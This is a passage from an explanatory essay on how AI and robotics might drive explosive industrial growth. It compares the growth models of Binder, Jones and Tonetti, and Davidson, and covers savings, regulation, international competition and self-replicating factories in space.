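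Some readers think the report is too optimistic. One commenter on Forethought's podcast page gives less than a 5% chance that launch costs will fall to $100 per kilogram or that Starship will fly daily by 2032. Another, in a discussion of *Will we really put data centers in space*, doubts that chips would be as reliable in orbit as on the ground. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, the rate in one of Meta's data centres, and that nobody replaces them, so 38% have failed after five years. The failure rate is uncertain, but under full automation, robots could make the repairs, which would make the problem much smaller.

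Seed factories need far fewer launches than data centres. Landing a kilogram on the Moon requires putting about four kilograms into low Earth orbit, so the 100-ton NASA seed would need about three Starship loads and the Metzger seed one or two. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, lifting the roughly 400 tons needed for the NASA seed into low Earth orbit would cost about $600 million, not counting the rest of the journey. Cheaper rockets would help, but the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a working seed.

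Launch capacity would matter more if industry on Earth tried to export machinery in bulk. US regulators currently allow at most 145 Starship launches a year, enough to land about 5,400 tonnes on the Moon. At that rate, delivering a million tonnes (the starting mass in the Mercury calculation) even to the Moon would take more than 180 years. The government could raise the limit, and a much larger industry could build many more rockets, but both would take time.

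Extremely fast growth on Earth might even delay the move into space. In Forethought's speculative scenario, companies in an industrial explosion are in such a hurry that they burn oil and gas on Earth before investing in space. Binder's figures make this plausible, since the economy he models grows considerably faster with fossil fuels than with today's solar plants.

### How hard would these machines be to build?

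Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought much harder about how capable AI will be than about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. In some forecasts, AI develops near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of automating research, but these forecasts rarely cover what building the spacecraft would involve. Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it.

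According to the essay, Armstrong and Sandberg worked through the physics of dismantling planets, but such studies don't include explicit assumptions about AI. The essay also describes the growth of fruit fly populations as weak evidence about machines. Binder's solar power system, which covers only Earth, may be the only public example of the kind of work the essay calls for.

The Metzger model is at least a partial second example. It specifies how intelligent the robots must be in each generation, from insect level at first to monkey level by the end, and tests what happens if they work three times faster or slower. With the slower robots, the mass landed from Earth rises from 41 to 83 tonnes. But the model assumes that other people will advance AI on a set schedule, with robots reaching the level of a mouse by 2030 and a human by 2050. It doesn't address how much sooner a large number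 of very capable AI systems could design the machinery.

Epoch AI argues that we can set a lower limit on what a superintelligent system could develop, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what it would invent. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. Epoch AI also cites past predictions that came true, though it acknowledges picking the successes. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did.

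Most work on seed factories shows that they are possible, but doesn't estimate their doubling time. Such an estimate would need a list of every part in the seed, the time it takes to make each one from local material, and the share that must come from Earth. The NASA and Metzger studies provide part of this list, but mostly for the heavy, simple machinery. Chips and precision parts are a small share of the mass, but how soon a factory could make them might determine the growth rate.

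## Would people and states choose to grow this fast?

People would probably not choose the maximum rate, because it would leave them nothing to consume. If they saved a little over half of what the economy made, the doubling time in Binder's growth model would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 years. Regulators, suppliers and rival states also affect whether and where such growth starts, but the model includes none of them.

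### How much would people save?

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates savings with the Ramsey model, which economists use to weigh consumption now against more consumption later. If *g*ₘ is the maximum growth rate, the best rate for consumers is

*g* = (*g*ₘ − *ρ*) / *η*.

The discount rate *ρ* measures how much less people care about consumption a year from now than consumption today, partly because they might not live to enjoy it. The other number, *η*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. A high *η* discourages saving, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to go without today.

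| | Emergency hours | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested | 0.59 (doubles in 1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Ramsey savings | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

These results correspond to an *η* of about 1.5 and a *ρ* of about 0.1, with people saving 54–60% of output. Binder cites estimates of *η* from 1 to 2, which would give doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years at emergency hours. Fear could matter as much as *η*. If people discounted the future at 0.3 a year because they thought they might lose everything within a few years, the doubling time would be 3.6 years.

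In his essay for general readers, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He seems to have halved a growth rate that leaves out construction lags and the rising cost of mining. Including both gives a doubling time of about 28 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* applies the same reinvestment adjustment to better production methods, so its doubling times of four to eight months would become roughly seven to 14 months.

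Binder doesn't put much weight on the Ramsey model. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, he writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of savings, since an arms race would push saving up and attractive new consumer goods would push it down. He tries a range of fixed savings rates instead, and lets people save less whenever their consumption would otherwise fall below today's level. With equipment running day and night, energy output takes this long to double:

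| Share of output saved | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6–5.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Saving has a fairly small effect on the first doubling but matters more afterwards. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes another 1.9 years at the highest savings rates and 3.2 years at a 30% rate. People who save 60–80% also consume more than low savers within a few years.

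### Competition

Binder expects the companies and countries that own the machines to reinvest most of their output, because anyone who didn't would fall behind. In Part 1, he imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One saves everything, while the other saves half and so grows at 0.40. After two years, the first has grown by a factor of *e*^1.6 = 4.95 and the second by *e*^0.8 = 2.23. The first then produces 2.2 times as much as the second, which Binder rounds to twice. With his growth rate that includes lags and mining costs, it would produce about 1.8 times as much.

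The example's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out what the second country does with the other half. If it builds weapons, after two years it will have an arsenal worth a year and a half of its original output, while the thrifty country will have none. Weapons don't make more machines, so a growth model counts them as consumption. Military competition could therefore slow growth if countries expect to fight soon, and speed it up if they expect a long rivalry.

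Governments also differ in how much consumption they can suppress. In the notes to its podcast episode on AI and the physical world, Forethought suggests that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and could win industrial dominance after losing the race to develop AI. Forced saving is one plausible source of that advantage, but judging by the table above, it wouldn't help much in the first few years.

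### Who would buy it all?

Companies build factories because they expect someone will eventually want the product. If output doubles every year, people might soon have all the cars and furniture they can use, and investors would have no reason to build more.

For the first few doublings, this wouldn't be a serious problem. Most of the output would be machinery and buildings, which other factories would buy, and consumers are far from satisfied. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If people consumed half of output instead of the four-fifths that Americans consume now, total output would have to rise about 16-fold, or four doublings, to reach that standard.

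Buyers also need an income. Binder thinks wages might hold up during the boom, because investors would bid for construction workers and idle factories would reopen. Prices of physical goods would rise at first for the same reason. Once robots did the work, most people could buy things only if they owned shares in the machines or the government gave them money. Growth could continue even if they had neither, because the owners could order more factories, weapons or monuments. Binder compares such a country to a state that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens.

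Ordinary consumer demand could therefore justify perhaps half of the eight or so doublings that Earth has room for, but it is a poor explanation for the 44 needed to use all the Sun's energy. Anyone who kept growing that far would probably want power over rivals or have a very large project in mind.

### If machines can't do everything

Binder argues that if people still had to do one industrial task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the same problem with a formal growth model and forecast much smaller gains. In their model, output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

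In their model, the economy produces output by combining a large number of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how far it can. At zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and at one or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, output would rise by a factor of

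(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

About a third of GDP pays for cognitive work. Automating all of it perfectly would raise output by only 50%, because the other two-thirds of the economy would be no more productive than before. But the gain depends heavily on *σ*, falling to 14% when *σ* is 0.25, while output more than triples when *σ* is 0.75.

If machines did 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, the formula gives a 20-fold gain. This matches Binder's figure only by coincidence, because the two rest on different assumptions. Binder assumes that workers can move to the remaining task but that one task can't substitute for another. The formula assumes some substitution, with all workers staying in their old jobs. If workers started out spread evenly over all the tasks and could also move, the gain would be 20 × 20 = 400-fold. Counting from today, it would be about 25-fold, because machines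 already do 81% of tasks on Jones and Tonetti's measure. So even if 5% of tasks always needed people, output could double at least four times before growth slowed to the rate at which people improve.

The slow forecast must therefore have other causes, one of which is the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of a century of automation, and set up their model to match its history from 1950 to 2023. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people at it, and they improve about five percentage points a year faster than people do. At that pace, whether machines will eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. If they do, growth becomes explosive, as in Binder's model, but much later. Binder instead asks what happens once robots and AI can do every industrial task.

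Another cause is saving. The model fixes investment at 20% of GDP and starts with capital worth three years of output. Each year, 5% of that capital wears out. Without better machines or more workers, such an economy would grow at only 1.7% a year (0.20/3 − 0.05) even if fully automated. Investing half of output would raise this to about 12%. Binder's rates are higher still, mainly because his economy makes machines instead of houses and shops.

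The two forecasts also measure different things. In a weak-links economy, steel output could rise a thousandfold while GDP rose by half, because steel would become nearly worthless and people would spend their money on whatever remained scarce. An industrial explosion depends on whether the remaining human tasks are part of making machines. Most of Jones and Tonetti's examples, such as running a kindergarten class or comforting a patient with dementia, are not. But they also mention rewiring a renovated building, and construction makes up almost a fifth of Binder's fastest-growing economy.

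Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary, and their automation rates come from asking ChatGPT how many tasks machines did in each period. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the US private sector would have lost all its productivity growth since then. In another version, they estimate a loss of 87%. Their forecast is also sensitive to how much AI improves research. If AI made research 25% more productive, output would be 22% above trend after 20 years instead of 4%.

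The model is good evidence that partial automation can be disappointing, but it provides little evidence about what would follow full automation. Similarly, Binder's model shows that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* says that basic growth models predict accelerating growth under full automation, but calls this "strong but not unfaltering evidence" because bottlenecks other than labour may also hold growth back today.

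### Regulation and slow adoption

Earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth, as the sceptic points out in *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate about AI and growth. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that explosive growth would require frictionless adoption, in which data centres get permits instantly and businesses change their methods immediately. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power in the United States, and automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace human operators. Rinehart expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with general human abilities, in his lifetime, but doubts it will be adopted that quickly.

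Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because a business can employ them without reorganising.

In his simple model of the transition, investing 0.1% of GDP a year instead of 13% delays the first doubling by only about seven years, which supports his view. The electricity example is mostly about old factories replacing equipment that still worked, whereas here a few new factories could outgrow the old ones. But the new factories would still need land, power and machinery, so they couldn't entirely avoid other people's rules and delays.

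Permits would delay growth less than one might expect, because a company can apply two years early, before it has committed any steel. But if industry doubled every year, officials would have to process about a thousand times as many applications after ten years. If people had to read them all, the permit office would hold back growth. A fixed limit on land use or pollution would stop growth once industry reached it.

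According to the notes to Moorhouse's interview, Binder's yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is probably true of the rules that American industry already follows, since the accounts Binder uses include their costs, but it can't be true of a ban.

Binder doesn't think a ban would last. If one US state prohibited the robots, a neighbour would take the business. If the United States and China both held back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and any country that went ahead would become vastly richer within a few years. Even a country with 1% of world output would overtake the rest of the world combined in less than seven years if its output doubled every year while everyone else's stayed the same.

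However, a small country would have to import its first machines and chips, and the most advanced chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A ban backed by the countries where such suppliers are based would be much easier to enforce than one that relied on every government in the world. The ban would probably weaken over time as other countries learned to make the same equipment.

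### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output never change. In his Forethought essay, Davidson therefore considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, using the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so the larger country also grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other:

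| Leader's share reaches | Leader's output grows | Others' output grows | Leader's doubling time, if it starts at 30 years | If it starts at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.9 years | 3 weeks |
| 99% | 196-fold | 3-fold | 8 weeks | 2 days |

Reaching 90% looks physically possible, but reaching 99% would be hard on Earth, whatever the rivals did. If each unit of output took as much energy as it does now, the leader would use about 2,100 TW. To supply that, Binder's solar panels would have to cover more than a third of the world's land, far more than any country owns. Better technology might get more output from each watt, but the leader would probably have to expand onto the oceans, into other countries or into space.

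Trade also weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut off trade today, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% would be 200%, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output by eight instead.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

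Cutting off trade would cause large economic losses, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, which leaves their shares of world output unchanged. He suggests that a few weeks of slower growth might be worth accepting for dominance, but this assumes that output doubles in about a week. If it doubled every year, recovering from a threefold loss would take 19 months. A gradual separation would cause smaller losses.

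Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating something is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. A rival can also buy a robot or a chip and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build robots. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with German machines, and those robots then build more robots in Germany.

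Davidson concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and the United States isn't currently organised to do that. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led group of countries extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also try to outgrow the world.

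Such a group of countries might worry that some of its members would go on to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital against the rest of the world's $400 trillion, and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month. He doesn't expect growth that fast immediately after AGI arrives, though he has since said it looks more plausible if AI research has already sped up dramatically by then. If the company's capital doubled once a year, catching up would take almost nine years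 even if everyone else's stayed constant.

### Suppliers that nobody can replace quickly

A leader in AI might still depend on companies such as ASML. It could try to buy ASML, steal its designs or offer its suppliers more money. If its AI were much more capable than anyone else's, it might also design better machines itself.

None of these would be quick. Some of the knowledge is in engineers' heads or on computers with no internet connection. ASML's factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so copying them would probably take months at least, even for a very capable AI system. Meanwhile, ASML could work with the leader's closest rival. If that rival were only six months behind, ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits.

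Fast growth would give the supplier more power if the leader can't expand without new ASML machines. A six-month delay would then lose the leader a factor of 1.4 in growth at one doubling a year, but a factor of 64 at one doubling a month. If the leader can manage with the chips it has, or with simpler ones that it can make itself, fast growth soon makes the supplier unimportant. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest if the leader's AI stays ahead for years, giving the suppliers nobody else to sell to.

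### What changes in space

Saving would be easier in space. A factory on the Moon would have no population to feed, and sending most goods back to Earth would be expensive, so it could reinvest nearly everything it made. The maximum growth rate is therefore a more realistic assumption for a seed factory than for a country. However, the factory's owners would have to wait a long time for any return. A private investor who could double their money every year on Earth would have little reason to accept that wait while Earth still had room to grow, but a government might accept it in order to claim territory.

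The leader would also need to keep its technology secret for less time in space than on Earth, where it has to stop rivals from copying its machines for as long as it wants to stay ahead. Davidson argues that the leader could make a temporary lead permanent by taking space resources first. A rival that later copied the machines would find the best sites occupied. This works only if other countries respect the claim or can't challenge it.

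Few companies or governments could launch a hundred tons of machinery to the Moon. Binder's argument that someone would always say yes is weaker for space, at least at first, because a handful of countries could agree to hold back and could see each other's launches. The country with the best AI might also depend on another country's rockets, much as it depends on ASML for chips. Both obstacles would shrink as growing industries on Earth made rockets cheaper and more common.

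Governments can stop regions on Earth from breaking away, but they could find an asteroid colony harder to control because it might be months of travel from the nearest police. If the colony could copy itself without supplies from home, the group that ran it could outgrow the country that sent it.

Interference by rivals may be the largest obstacle. A 100-ton seed that doubled every year would weigh about 100,000 tons after ten years. Another country could still destroy it at that size, and its owner would lose ten years of growth. The launch sites on Earth would be vulnerable too. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his essay, so his argument about space applies only if rivals leave the factory alone for years while it grows.
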